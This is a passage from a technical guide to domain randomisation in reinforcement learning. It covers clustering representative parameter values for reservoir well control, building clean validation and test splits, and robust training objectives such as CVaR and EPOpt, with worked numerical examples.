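A second paper by Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), *Robust optimal well control using an adaptive multi-grid reinforcement learning framework*, explains that the uncertainty that matters for control is in how the reservoir responds, not in the permeability itself. Comparing the permeability fields directly, cell by cell, would take even less computation because it needs no simulation, but it can misjudge how differently two reservoirs respond. Moving a wide channel of permeable rock slightly to one side changes many cells but may hardly affect the flow, while adding a thin barrier across the channel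 changes few cells and can stop the flow. Comparing responses also avoids having to weigh parameters with different units against each other, such as deciding how many kilograms of mass count as much as a 0.1 change in friction.

The idea comes from geostatistics, the statistics of quantities that vary in space. In *Representing Spatial Uncertainty Using Distances and Kernels*, Scheidt and Caers (2009) wanted to estimate the uncertainty of a production forecast when hundreds of rock models were plausible and a full simulation of each took too long. They illustrate their solution with 30 pairs of numbers $(x_1,x_2)$ that form three clear groups. The quantity of interest, $0.5x_1+x_2^3$, is similar for two of the groups. Clustering with a distance that approximates differences in this quantity gives two representatives that reproduce its distribution well, whereas clustering the pairs themselves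 would give three, two of them nearly redundant.

For a synthetic reservoir, Scheidt and Caers chose 15 of 405 models. They computed the distances between models with a fast approximate flow simulator, then ran the slow simulator only on those 15. The approximate distances had a correlation of 0.77 with the differences in oil rate from the slow simulator, which they found sufficient. They rejected a purely geometric distance between the channel patterns because it correlated poorly with flow. Other work still uses geometric comparison because it needs no simulations. In *Using an integrated multidimensional scaling and clustering method*, Mahjour smooths three-dimensional models of the rock and compares them directly before clustering.

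Reservoir engineers also use representative models in robust well optimisation, where they look for the one schedule of well settings that does best on average over many models. The optimiser has to simulate every candidate schedule on every model in the list, so cutting the list from 1,000 models to 16 cuts the number of simulations per schedule in the same proportion. Reinforcement learning does not get this saving, because each episode uses only one model, however long the list is.

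### A worked example

Suppose a designer draws eight parameter values, and the neutral response of each is a single number: 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.0. The distance between two values is the difference between their responses. K-means with three clusters gives the following grouping. The last column contains made-up returns for a policy X on each representative.

| Responses in the cluster | Representative | Share of the draws | Return of policy X |
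|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.2 | 4/8 | 0.9 |
| 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.1 | 3/8 | 0.7 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 1/8 | 0.2 |

The plain average of the three returns is 0.60. But half of the draws belong to the first cluster and only one in eight to the last. Weighting each return by its cluster's share gives

$$\tfrac{4}{8}(0.9)+\tfrac{3}{8}(0.7)+\tfrac{1}{8}(0.2)=0.7375,$$

or about 0.74. The choice of weights can decide which policy looks better. A more even policy Y with returns of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 has a plain average of 0.65, so it beats X. With the shares as weights, Y scores only 0.67 and X wins.

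Scheidt and Caers weight each representative by the size of its cluster. Dixit and ElSheikh weight all 16 representatives equally, both in training and in the average returns they report. Equal weights can be sensible in training because they give the policy more training on rare values. In a reported average, however, they treat every cluster as equally likely, so the result no longer estimates the expected return under the uncertainty distribution.

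The shares are estimates, and if one draw out of eight falls in a cluster, the 95% confidence interval for that cluster's true share runs from 0.3% to 53%. With 1,000 draws, the share of a cluster that holds a sixteenth of them has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Even with good weights, 0.74 is a training return, and it reflects performance across the clusters only if the policy does as well on the rest of each cluster as on the representative it trained on.

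The third cluster contains only its representative, so training on it leaves nothing in the cluster to hold out. If the designer holds it out instead, the policy never trains on anything like it. Drawing more values until the cluster has several members fixes this, so it makes sense to check the cluster sizes before training.

The designer also has to choose the number of clusters. A scree plot shows the total squared distance that remains for each possible number, and the usual advice is to stop where the curve flattens. For the eight values it looks like this:

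| Number of clusters | Remaining squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.04 |

Adding a fourth cluster gains very little, so three is a reasonable choice. Two would be a poor choice because k-means would put 4.0 by itself and represent the other seven values by 1.5, which lies in the gap between the two groups those values form and is typical of neither.

Nasir and Durlofsky (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal well control in subsurface systems*, used a scree plot to choose 45 clusters for 1,000 models in one case and 40 for 2,500 models in another. Scheidt and Caers set the number of clusters to the number of slow simulations they could run. Dixit and ElSheikh used 16 for two very different kinds of permeability field. A scree plot shows only how well the centres summarise the responses, so the designer should still check that training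 on more centres does not improve the return on the validation set.

### The coverage argument

Dixit and ElSheikh justify the short list by arguing that a policy trained on one permeability field should remain nearly optimal on any field within some distance $\delta$ of it, because the flow equations are continuous. If every field in the distribution lies within $\delta$ of a training field, a policy trained on all the training fields should be nearly optimal on the whole distribution.

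Some notation makes it easier to see what this requires. Let $J^*(\xi)$ be the return of the reference solution, the best controls for a known value $\xi$. The policy's regret is $J^*(\xi)-J(\pi,\xi)$. Suppose that the regret is at most $\eta$ on every representative, and that neither $J^*$ nor $J(\pi,\cdot)$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Then for any value $\xi'$ within $\delta$ of a representative $\xi$,

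$$J^*(\xi')-J(\pi,\xi')\;\le\;\big[J^*(\xi)+\varepsilon\big]-\big[J(\pi,\xi)-\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;\eta+2\varepsilon.$$

So the conclusion does follow if $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small and the neighbourhoods cover everything. None of these conditions is automatic.

For $\eta$ to be small, a single network has to do well on every representative. If the representatives require different actions, the network has to tell them apart in time to choose the right one. Adding representatives does not help with this. In the sliding-puck task of Ramos and colleagues, a policy trained on a hundred perfectly spaced friction values would still have to choose its stroke before it knew the friction.

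Dixit and ElSheikh encountered a milder version of the problem in a reservoir with one injection well in the middle and four production wells at the corners. Every field starts in the same state, so the policy has to take the same first action in all of them, although the best first action depends on the field. They fixed the first of the five actions, with all wells equally open, and used the policy from the second onward, when the observations had begun to differ. This removes a source of confusion in training, but the fixed first action still lowers performance on fields where a different one would have been better.

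The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the task. Continuity guarantees that some small enough neighbourhood exists, but not that 16 of them will cover the distribution. In their conclusions, Dixit and ElSheikh list the link between distance and performance as an assumption. This assumption is risky for tasks with thresholds, such as LunarLander, where a slightly weaker engine can turn a soft landing into a crash. K-means minimises the total squared distance rather than limiting the size of each neighbourhood, so it may leave a few values far from any centre. The designer can at least compute the largest distance from any draw to its representative, which in the worked example is 0.3, between 1.5 and 1.2.

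The number of neighbourhoods also grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the system can vary. If each neighbourhood spans a tenth of the range in every direction, one parameter needs 10, three parameters need 1,000, and the 25 parameters of Boitel and Zhang's heating system need $10^{25}$. In three dimensions, sixteen values amount to about two and a half per direction. In Dixit and ElSheikh's first case, three numbers describe the whole permeability field: the width of a channel and its position at either end. Their second case uses random fields on a grid of 3,721 cells.

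Clustering fields by their responses can help because fields with thousands of cells may differ in only a few ways that affect the flow. Multidimensional scaling gives some indication of this. If a few dimensions reproduce the distances between the neutral responses well, those responses vary in few ways, and a short list of fields might cover them.

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) use a similar argument for evaluation in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*. In their method, a teacher program chooses training environments for a student policy and needs a summary of what the student can already do. They argue that the student's scores on a finite set of representative environments are enough. Their proof assumes that each parameter $i$ has a step size $\delta_i$ such that changing the parameter by up to $\delta_i$ changes performance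 by at most $\varepsilon_i$. They then place a grid over the parameter space so that every environment is close to a grid point and their scores differ by at most $\sum_i\varepsilon_i$.

This claim is weaker than the one about training, because the student's scores at the grid points can be informative even if it performs poorly at all of them. But it relies on the same smoothness assumption, which must hold for every policy the student passes through while learning. The grid also multiplies in size with each added parameter. The proof treats the errors as tending to zero, but on any fixed grid they stay as large as the change in performance between a grid point and the edge of its neighbourhood. In their experiments, Li and colleagues divided each parameter's range into intervals and sampled combinations at random instead of using the full grid, so the theorem does not guarantee that their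 set was representative.

### When the distances mislead

The distances are computed from simulations with neutral controls, but the policy will use other controls. Two drones of different mass fall in almost the same way with their rotors off, so a neutral simulation would put them in the same cluster, even though they need different thrust to hover. In a reservoir with all wells equally open, water mostly follows the easiest path, so the simulation may reveal little about rock that the water would reach only after a policy had closed the wells along that path. Shirangi and Durlofsky (2016), in *A general method to select representative models for decision making*, describe the same difficulty in well optimisation, where it is hard to find a subset that matches the flow statistics of the full set, especially when the decisions change.

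Ideally the distance would compare the best controls for each value, but finding those requires the heavy computation that the designer is trying to avoid. A precaution that takes less computation is to simulate each value under several control sequences and add up the distances. The designer can also check the clusters after training by running the learned policy on about a hundred of the original draws and recomputing the distances between them. If values from the same cluster now behave differently, the clusters need to be redone.

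These runs also directly test the coverage argument. If it holds, regret should be low near the representatives and rise with distance from them. If regret is unrelated to distance, the distance measures the wrong thing. Scheidt and Caers report that, for forecasting, a weaker correlation between distance and response requires more representatives, and that with no correlation the method does no better than random selection.

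Flattening the distances onto a plane introduces another error. For example, no arrangement on a plane can preserve the distances between four responses that are all equally far from one another. Values whose responses differ mainly in a third direction can land close together and share a cluster. Scheidt and Caers reported a correlation of 0.79 between the plane distances and the original ones in an illustration, and 0.9 in their main case, where they used three dimensions. Dixit and ElSheikh used two dimensions and did not report a correlation. Two dimensions are easier to plot, but k-means works just as well in five or ten.

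Finally, cluster centres tend to leave out the extremes. In the worked example, the lowest response, 1.0, was left out, while 4.0 was selected because it was far enough from everything else to form its own cluster. The figures in Scheidt and Caers give a rough idea of how much can be lost. They published summary statistics for the oil rate in all 405 models and in the 15 representatives, but every column has the same kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are), 1.7998. This is the kurtosis of 100 evenly spaced numbers, so the statistics probably describe the axis used to plot each probability curve and not the oil rates themselves. If so, the variances show how wide the curves were. With kernel k-means, a variant that can find clusters with curved boundaries, the curve for the representatives was 78% as wide as the curve for all 405 models at 2,000 days and 69% as wide at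 6,000 days.

Fifteen models chosen at random would usually miss part of the range too, so the gaps left by clustering are not a reason to prefer random selection. A designer who worries about the worst cases should add a few extreme values to the list by hand, with small weights if the score is meant to be an average.

### Other ways to choose the values

K-medoids is similar to k-means but requires each centre to be one of the actual values. It minimises the total distance from the members of each cluster to their centre. It needs only the table of distances, so it works without multidimensional scaling and avoids the resulting distortion. In the worked example it would keep 2.1 and 4.0 but could choose either 1.1 or 1.2 for the first cluster, since each has a total distance of 0.6 to the other members.

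Nasir and Durlofsky avoid the table of distances differently. They simulate every model, extract numerical features that describe its flow, and run k-means on those features. They then use k-medoids to identify the representatives. The larger difference is that they keep the representatives out of training and use them to choose between versions of the policy. In their first case, the policy trained on 952 of the 1,000 models. Each update used six models from each of the 45 clusters, for a total of 270 simulations.

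This seems a better use of clustering when new values are easy to generate. Every update covers every kind of behaviour the clusters distinguish, and the policy trains on hundreds of different models with the same computation per episode as training on the representatives alone. It is therefore less likely to overfit to a few fields, although Nasir and Durlofsky still saw overfitting when they trained for much longer. Drawing equally from every cluster again overrepresents small clusters. A designer who wants to maximise the average return can correct this by drawing from each cluster in proportion to its size.

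A Latin hypercube design selects training values without running simulations. To choose 16 values, the designer divides the range of each parameter into 16 equally probable strips and picks values so that every strip of every parameter contains exactly one. The values then follow the uncertainty distribution in each parameter, and their results can be averaged without cluster weights. The method would suit Dixit and ElSheikh's first case, with its three numbers. It is less suited to a field with thousands of cells, unless the designer first describes the field with a few numbers. It also ignores the responses when spreading the values over the parameters, so several values may produce similar responses.

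*Reservoir Geological Uncertainty Reduction* lists further methods from reservoir engineering. One is to rank the models by a simple property, such as the amount of oil in place, and pick models at chosen points in the ranking. Another is to choose a subset whose probability distribution is close to that of the full set. The subset size needed varies widely between problems. Scheidt and Caers kept under 4% of their models, while a groundwater study, *Using Cluster Analysis of Hydraulic Conductivity Realizations to Reduce Computational Time*, found that 25% may be enough with a suitable clustering method and distance.

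Scheidt and Caers compared clustering with ranking at an equal budget of 15 slow simulations, and clustering gave more accurate estimates of the low, middle and high oil rates. It did better even when both methods used the same fast simulator. This is good evidence for clustering as a forecasting tool, although it comes from one synthetic reservoir. However, the comparison was with ranking rather than random selection, and forecasting the oil rate under given controls is a different problem from training a policy.

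Neither Dixit and ElSheikh nor Nasir and Durlofsky compared clustering with random selection for policy training. Dixit and ElSheikh trained a fixed-setting policy on a single field, and it did poorly on unseen fields. This supports training on 16 fields rather than one, but 16 random fields might have done as well as the 16 chosen by clustering.

A simple comparison would be to train one group of policies on the cluster representatives, a second on random lists of the same length, with a new list for each run, and a third on a fresh draw in every episode. All three groups would get the same number of episodes and the same test set, drawn at random from the uncertainty distribution. If the fresh draws do as well as the representatives, the designer can skip the clustering.

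## Building the held-out set and keeping it separate

A policy can do well on parameter values close to those used in training and fail on values further away, so a held-out score means little unless the reader knows where the held-out values came from. Designers use five main kinds of held-out set to answer different questions.

| Held-out set | Question |
|---|---|
| Fresh draws from the uncertainty distribution | How well will the policy do on average if the distribution is right? |
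| One random member of each cluster | Does a policy trained on the representatives also work on the rest of each cluster? |
| Representatives withheld from training | Does the policy cope with a typical example of every kind of behaviour? |
| Values in a gap inside the training range | Does the policy cope with values between those it trained on? |
| Values beyond the training range | What happens if the designer's range was too narrow? |

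### Test values from the same distribution

Fresh draws from the uncertainty distribution are the natural choice for the main score. If that distribution is right, the real system is one more draw from it, so the average return on fresh draws estimates how well the policy will do on the real system. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, split their sampled environments into training and verification sets for this reason, and their statistical guarantee covers new environments from the same distribution.

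When a program generates each environment from a random seed, as in CoinRun, fresh seeds are practically the only option for the held-out set. Seeds have no meaningful order, so nobody can choose one that lies between or beyond the training seeds. Kirk and colleagues think that testing on a few held-out seeds after training on the rest should be the standard evaluation in reinforcement learning. But they consider it a weak test of generalisation, because it mainly checks that the policy has not memorised its training environments.

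Dixit and ElSheikh trained on their 16 cluster representatives and tested on 16 other permeability fields, one chosen at random from each cluster. The test covers every kind of behaviour, but it is mild because each test field shares a cluster with a training field and so has a near neighbour in the training set. In the earlier example with eight responses, the possible test values from the first cluster are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, all within 0.3 of the training value of 1.2. A policy could pass this test and still fail on fields that differ slightly more from the training fields.

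If the test values come from the pool that was clustered, they also influence the choice of training values. Without the test value 1.5, the first cluster's representative would be 1.1, 0.4 away from 1.5. Including 1.5 moves the representative to 1.2 and shortens the distance to 0.3. The effect is much smaller in a cluster of 60 fields, where a single field hardly moves the centre. Drawing the test set separately, outside the clustered pool, removes the effect.

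A test can still be valid when its fields have near neighbours in the training set. If the real reservoir comes from the same distribution, it will probably also lie near one of the representatives, and most fresh draws would be about as close. But the test gives no information about a reservoir unlike any of the 1,000 sampled fields. Sixteen fields is also a small test set. If a policy fails on 5% of fields, 16 random draws will include none of the failures 44% of the time.

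Nasir and Durlofsky withheld the representatives and trained on the other members. This test is milder still, because each held-out value is in the middle of a group of training values. It works well for validation, since a few dozen values cover every cluster. Withholding whole clusters makes the test harder. In the eight-response example, withholding the cluster from 2.0 to 2.2 and training on the representatives 1.2 and 4.0 would put every test value at least 0.8 from the nearest training value.

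### Gaps inside the range

Interpolation means testing between training values, and extrapolation means testing beyond them. Papers use "interpolation" in two ways. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses it for testing on unseen values from within the training range. Kirk and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the policy trains on two separate ranges and is tested on values from the gap between them. For example, a designer might train on friction from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1.0, then test between 0.4 and 0.7.

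Holding out a gap in the parameter range directly tests whether return changes smoothly between neighbouring values, as training on a short list of values assumes. It also removes useful values from training. The designer can train a second policy on the full range for deployment, but the gap score then evaluates the training method, not the deployed policy.

With several parameters, a test can also use values seen in training but in new combinations. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies either friction or gravity from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1, and the test sets both to 0.5. They call this combinatorial interpolation, but by their own definition it is extrapolation. They define combinatorial interpolation as testing inside the convex hull of the training values, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle, and the test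 point lies outside it.

For a given mass, the grip of a foot on level ground is proportional to friction times gravity. In training this product never falls below 0.5, but in the test it is 0.25. Checking that each value occurred in training is therefore not enough, because the combination may create conditions that training did not cover.

### Values beyond the range

In *Quantification before Selection*, Xu, Ma and Li (2022) tested policies far outside their training range. Their method, Active Dynamics Preference, favours training values it has rarely used and values for which the policy predicts future reward poorly. They multiplied the default masses, friction coefficients and other physical quantities of four simulated robots by factors from 0.8 to 1.2 in training, 0.5 to 1.5 in validation and 0.2 to 2.0 in the test.

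This test involves more extrapolation when more parameters vary. When Xu and colleagues varied one parameter, they tested ten evenly spaced factors, three of which (0.8, 1.0 and 1.2) were in the training range. When they varied seven, they drew 1,000 random combinations from the test range. If the draws were uniform, each factor had a 22% chance of falling in the training range, a typical combination had five or six factors outside it, and only about one combination in 37,000 had all seven inside. On these combinations, Active Dynamics Preference averaged 2,155 for the two-legged Walker and uniform sampling averaged 1,738, both with standard deviations above 1,000. For HalfCheetah, the averages were almost equal, at 3,093 and 3,048.

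A test value's distance from the training range is a poor guide to its difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that even large changes to HalfCheetah's shin mass or foot friction did not reduce performance, but two simplified versions of their method failed on Hopper when its foot had a fifth of the normal mass. An extrapolation test is informative only if the parameter affects the return. Plotting the return against the parameter's value shows where the policy fails.

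Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to act correctly on parameter values unlike those it trained on, and they add that a test becomes harder with each parameter that goes outside its training range. They recommend reporting results on several test sets instead of a single score, and later protocols do this. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination* adds a test between interpolation and extrapolation, in which one parameter stays inside its training range and the other goes outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses 20 parameter values for training, 20 for an in-range test and 20 for an out-of-range test, and reports the average return for each set. If a policy does well in range and badly outside it, the designer knows to check before deployment that the parameter values will fall within the training range.

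### Why validation and test values must differ

A score used to choose a policy overestimates that policy's performance. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the policy's weights, at regular intervals, and the designer scores each one by its average return over 25 held-out episodes. Returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 200, roughly as in the quadrotor experiment, so each score has a standard error of $200/\sqrt{25}=40$. The checkpoints' true average returns also differ, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30.

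If both kinds of variation follow bell curves and are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40^2+30^2}=50$. Let $c_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the best of $n$ checkpoints scores

$$1{,}000+50\,c_n.$$

Only $30^2/50^2=36\%$ of its lead over the mean is real, so its true return averages $1{,}000+18\,c_n$.

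| Checkpoints compared | $c_n$ | Score of the winner | True return of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1,058 | 1,021 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1,093 | 1,034 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1,125 | 1,045 |

Comparing 20 checkpoints is worthwhile because the winner is on average 34 points better than a typical one. But the score used to select it overstates its return by about 60 points. If the designer picks the winner on a validation set and then scores it on a separate test set, the expected test score is its true average return, 1,034. More validation episodes would reduce the noise, but running them all on the same few parameter values would not be enough, because a checkpoint can happen to suit those values, and this would be detectable only on new ones.

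Keeping separate training, validation and test sets makes it possible to choose checkpoints without using the test set. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal, selects each method's checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and reserves the benchmark for the final score. Using the same rule for all methods also makes the comparison fairer, since a rival method that gets worse late in training is still judged by its best earlier checkpoint.

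Some researchers choose checkpoints without a separate validation set. *For SALE* (2023) uses training episodes and keeps the checkpoint with the best minimum return over a few of them, which favours consistent policies. If every episode has a freshly drawn parameter value, these episodes work much like a validation set. If the values come from a fixed training list, the episodes overstate performance on held-out values, as training return does. According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many implementations return the final policy. This avoids the upward bias of choosing by score, but the final policy may be worse than an earlier one.

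Active Dynamics Preference also uses its validation set to adjust how it selects training values, depending on whether the validation return has risen after each update. The policy never trains on the validation values, but results from factors of 0.5 to 1.5 still influence its training. The uniform-sampling baseline used the validation set only to choose its best saved policy. This difference probably gives Active Dynamics Preference only a small advantage. Still, only test factors below 0.5 or above 1.5 are outside the range that influenced the policy, and five of the ten factors in the single-parameter test meet that condition.

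### How test information leaks

The most common leak is tuning hyperparameters on the test values. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect of this by training 36,000 image and text classifiers. Each run tried 30 random hyperparameter settings, with eight models on each of five benchmarks, and the best setting was chosen once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised the average accuracy of every model. The increase averaged about 1.8 percentage points on the benchmark with the fewest examples (2,767) and 0.1 points on the one with the most (60,000).

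When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all the models on the test set, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the rankings. When they did this for one model at a time and kept the validation-tuned scores for the rest, 18 of the 40 models moved up. Tuning on the test set therefore distorts a comparison most when a researcher does it for a new method but not for the baselines. The effect could be larger in domain randomisation, where a test set may contain only 10 or 20 parameter values.

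Random seeds can leak in the same way. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes tuning a logic solver on one problem with one seed. The chosen settings gave the best results on that seed, but the gain did not carry over to 1,000 others. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found a similar risk in reinforcement learning and recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. A sign of either leak is that the tuned method loses its advantage on new values and new seeds.

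Choosing the best checkpoint by test score has the effect calculated above. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a simulated humanoid robot doing household tasks. The paper compared each run's best score among about 20 checkpoints, each tested on 100 episodes, with the average of its last five checkpoints. Over nine tasks, the best score was higher by an average of 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the method. Using the best score also changed the ranking of two methods on a plate-moving task. ACT had the higher best score, at 70.0% against 67.3% for Diffusion Policy, but Diffusion Policy had the higher average over the last five checkpoints, at 61.7% against 60.1%.

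Chance could explain much of ACT's lead. If 20 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 60%, and each was tested 100 times with independent errors, the best would score about 69% on average. Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 starting arrangements for every checkpoint, which probably makes the errors more alike and this effect smaller.

The largest gap in the study, 69.8 points for a method called DEAS on closing a dishwasher, has another likely cause. That task always starts from the same state, so the 100 episodes are nearly repetitions of one test, and a slight change in the policy can change the score a lot. Without this task, DEAS's average gap falls from 13.6 to 6.6 points, close to the other methods' averages.

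A researcher who watches the test return during training and stops the run at a high point causes the same leak, because the final policy is then the best checkpoint by test score, even though nobody formally selected it. Typical signs are runs of different lengths for different methods and curves that end at or just after their highest point. Continuing the runs to a common length shows whether the peak lasted. The tuning in the reservoir study was also meant to raise the evaluation return, as described later in the full case.

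When many projects reuse one test set over the years, each researcher may test only once, but the field still keeps the methods that happened to do well on those values. The damage may be smaller than theory suggests. Fregonara and colleagues review work that rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, and the order of the models stayed the same. With a simulator there is little reason to reuse a test set, since a new project can draw new values and only has to run the simulations. If established methods lose more performance than new ones on the new values, the old test set had probably influenced their development.

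Splitting data at too fine a level can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) includes a split that randomly assigns individual steps of planning problems to training or test, so steps from the same problem can appear in both. A model can then succeed by recognising the problem and applying what it memorised. In domain randomisation, the equivalent mistake is to split episodes instead of parameter values. Adding small random variations to a few measured values before splitting has the same effect, because variants of one measurement end up in both sets.

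To find near-duplicates, the designer can measure the distance from each test value to its nearest training value, then do the same for fresh draws from the uncertainty distribution, some of which will be close to a training value by chance. If the test values are much closer than the fresh draws, the test is probably easier than the real task. Another sign of near-duplicates is a return that is high on the closest test values and much lower on the rest.

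### A checklist for a clean split

1. Write down the claim the score should support, and choose the kind of held-out set that matches it.
2. Draw the test values before any clustering, tuning or training. Use a separate random seed and save the list.
3. Draw the validation values separately, and use them for every choice.
4. Split by parameter value, so that all episodes with one value stay on the same side. Keep variants of one measurement or one rock model together.
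5. If clustering selects the training values, leave the validation and test values out of the clustering.
6. Compare the distances from the test values to the training set with those of fresh draws.
7. Decide in advance how to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints and when to stop. Apply the same rules to every method.
8. Freeze the policy and run the test once. If the result leads to any change in the method, draw a new test set.
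9. Report the scores for fresh draws, gaps and values beyond the range separately, along with the ranges and the number of values in each set.

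## Training one policy over many values

After choosing separate training, validation and test values, the designer trains the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, except that domain randomisation changes the physics from one episode to the next.

### The training loop

1. Draw a parameter value from the training distribution or list and set the simulator to it.
2. Run one episode with the current policy, keeping the value fixed until the episode ends.
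3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on many processors at once until there is enough data for an update.
4. Update the policy on the pooled data from all the episodes, then discard the data.
5. At regular intervals, freeze the policy, switch off its random exploration, and record its average return on the training values and on the validation values.
6. Return to step 1 until the validation return stops improving or the simulation budget runs out.

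Pooling episodes in step 4 prevents an update from fitting the policy to a single parameter value. Dixit and ElSheikh ran 64 simulations of their first reservoir in parallel and collected 50 control steps from each before each update. An episode has five steps, so each update used 640 episodes, or about 40 for each of the 16 training fields. They then scored the policy on all 16 training and 16 evaluation fields, which added 32 simulations per update, or 5%.

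They made the updates with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. For each action in the data, PPO estimates the advantage $\hat A$, which is how much better the episode went after that action than the value network had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The data come from the old policy and say little about a very different one, so PPO discourages large changes. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

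$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A\big),$$

where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$. Dixit and ElSheikh set $c$ to 0.1. If the old policy chose a good action with probability 0.20, raising the probability above 0.22 brings no further gain. For a bad action, there is no gain in going below 0.18.

Randomised physics makes the advantage estimates noisier. A value network that does not receive the environment parameters predicts an average over easy and hard environments, so actions seem better than they are in easy environments and worse in hard ones. These errors cancel over many episodes, but they slow learning. Giving the parameters to the value network alone reduces the errors, and this is practical because only the policy has to run on the real system.

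The validation score in step 5 can reveal a failure that the training score cannot. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on 50 levels of a maze game (*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, 2021). During training, its return on new levels fell below that of the random policy it had started from.

Randomising many parameters at once lengthens training and can make the policy too cautious. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) therefore adds the uncertainties one at a time when training a policy to damp vibrations in a vehicle's powertrain. A penalty discourages the network from overwriting what it learned at earlier stages. A conventional controller, designed from an approximate linear model, provides the basic control signal, and the policy learns only a correction to it.

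### Mean, tail and worst case

The loop above maximises the mean return, because every episode counts equally. A designer who cares more about bad outcomes can give more weight to the parameter values on which the policy does worst. One way is to maximise the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of values, known as the conditional value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le q_\alpha(\pi)\big].$$

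Here the policy's return is at most $q_\alpha(\pi)$ on a fraction $\alpha$ of the values. The measure equals the mean return when $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst case, $\min_\xi J(\pi,\xi)$, as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (UOR-RL), let the user choose how quickly the weight declines from the worst value to the best. Let $h(\pi,\xi)$ be the share of parameter values on which the policy does no better than it does on $\xi$, so that $h$ is near 0 for the worst values and equals 1 for the best. The objective is

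$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\,W(h(\pi,\xi))\big],\qquad\text{for example with } W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k.$$

Setting $k=0$ gives the mean, and a large $k$ approaches the worst case. When $k$ is a whole number, the objective is the expected return on the worst of $k+1$ randomly drawn parameter values. To compute it, You and colleagues divide the parameter space into blocks, score the policy on one value from each, and sort the scores. The number of blocks needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

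Suppose a walking robot will meet one of five equally likely friction values, and three policies earn the following returns:

| Policy | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 30 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Cautious | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With $k=1$, the user-weighted objective gives the five values, from worst to best, weights of 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The objectives then rank the policies differently:

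| Policy | Mean | Worst 40% | User-weighted, $k=1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | **72** | 35 | 54.4 | 10 |
| Moderate | 64 | **47.5** | **55.2** | 30 |
| Cautious | 47 | 42.5 | 45.0 | **40** |

The worst-case objective averages 25 points less return than the mean objective but gains 30 points at very low friction. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure is. The fast policy is the natural choice if a fall only loses time, but one of the other two is safer if a fall destroys the robot and the reward does not reflect this.

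### Training on the worst episodes

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) maximises the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Before each update, it draws 240 parameter values and runs one episode on each. With $\alpha=0.1$, it updates the policy on the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. When $\alpha$ was small, using only the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable, probably because the policy had too few good episodes to learn from. *EPOpt* therefore uses all the episodes at first and switches to the worst ones later.

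The program ranks single episodes, although the objective concerns average returns. A low return may come from an unlucky start rather than a difficult parameter value, so the 24 worst episodes may not come from the 24 hardest values.

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that when a policy was trained on a single torso mass, the simulated Hopper robot fell over if the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained with EPOpt on masses averaging 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, worked almost equally well at every mass they tried. Another experiment separated the effect of training on the worst episodes from that of randomisation. They varied four quantities and trained one policy on all the episodes and another on the worst tenth. The second policy worked over a wider range of masses and friction values. Training on a smaller fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes reduced the variation in returns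 and slightly lowered the average. With $\alpha=0.05$, the average was 2,889 and the 10th percentile 2,633, but the 5th percentile was only 1,662.

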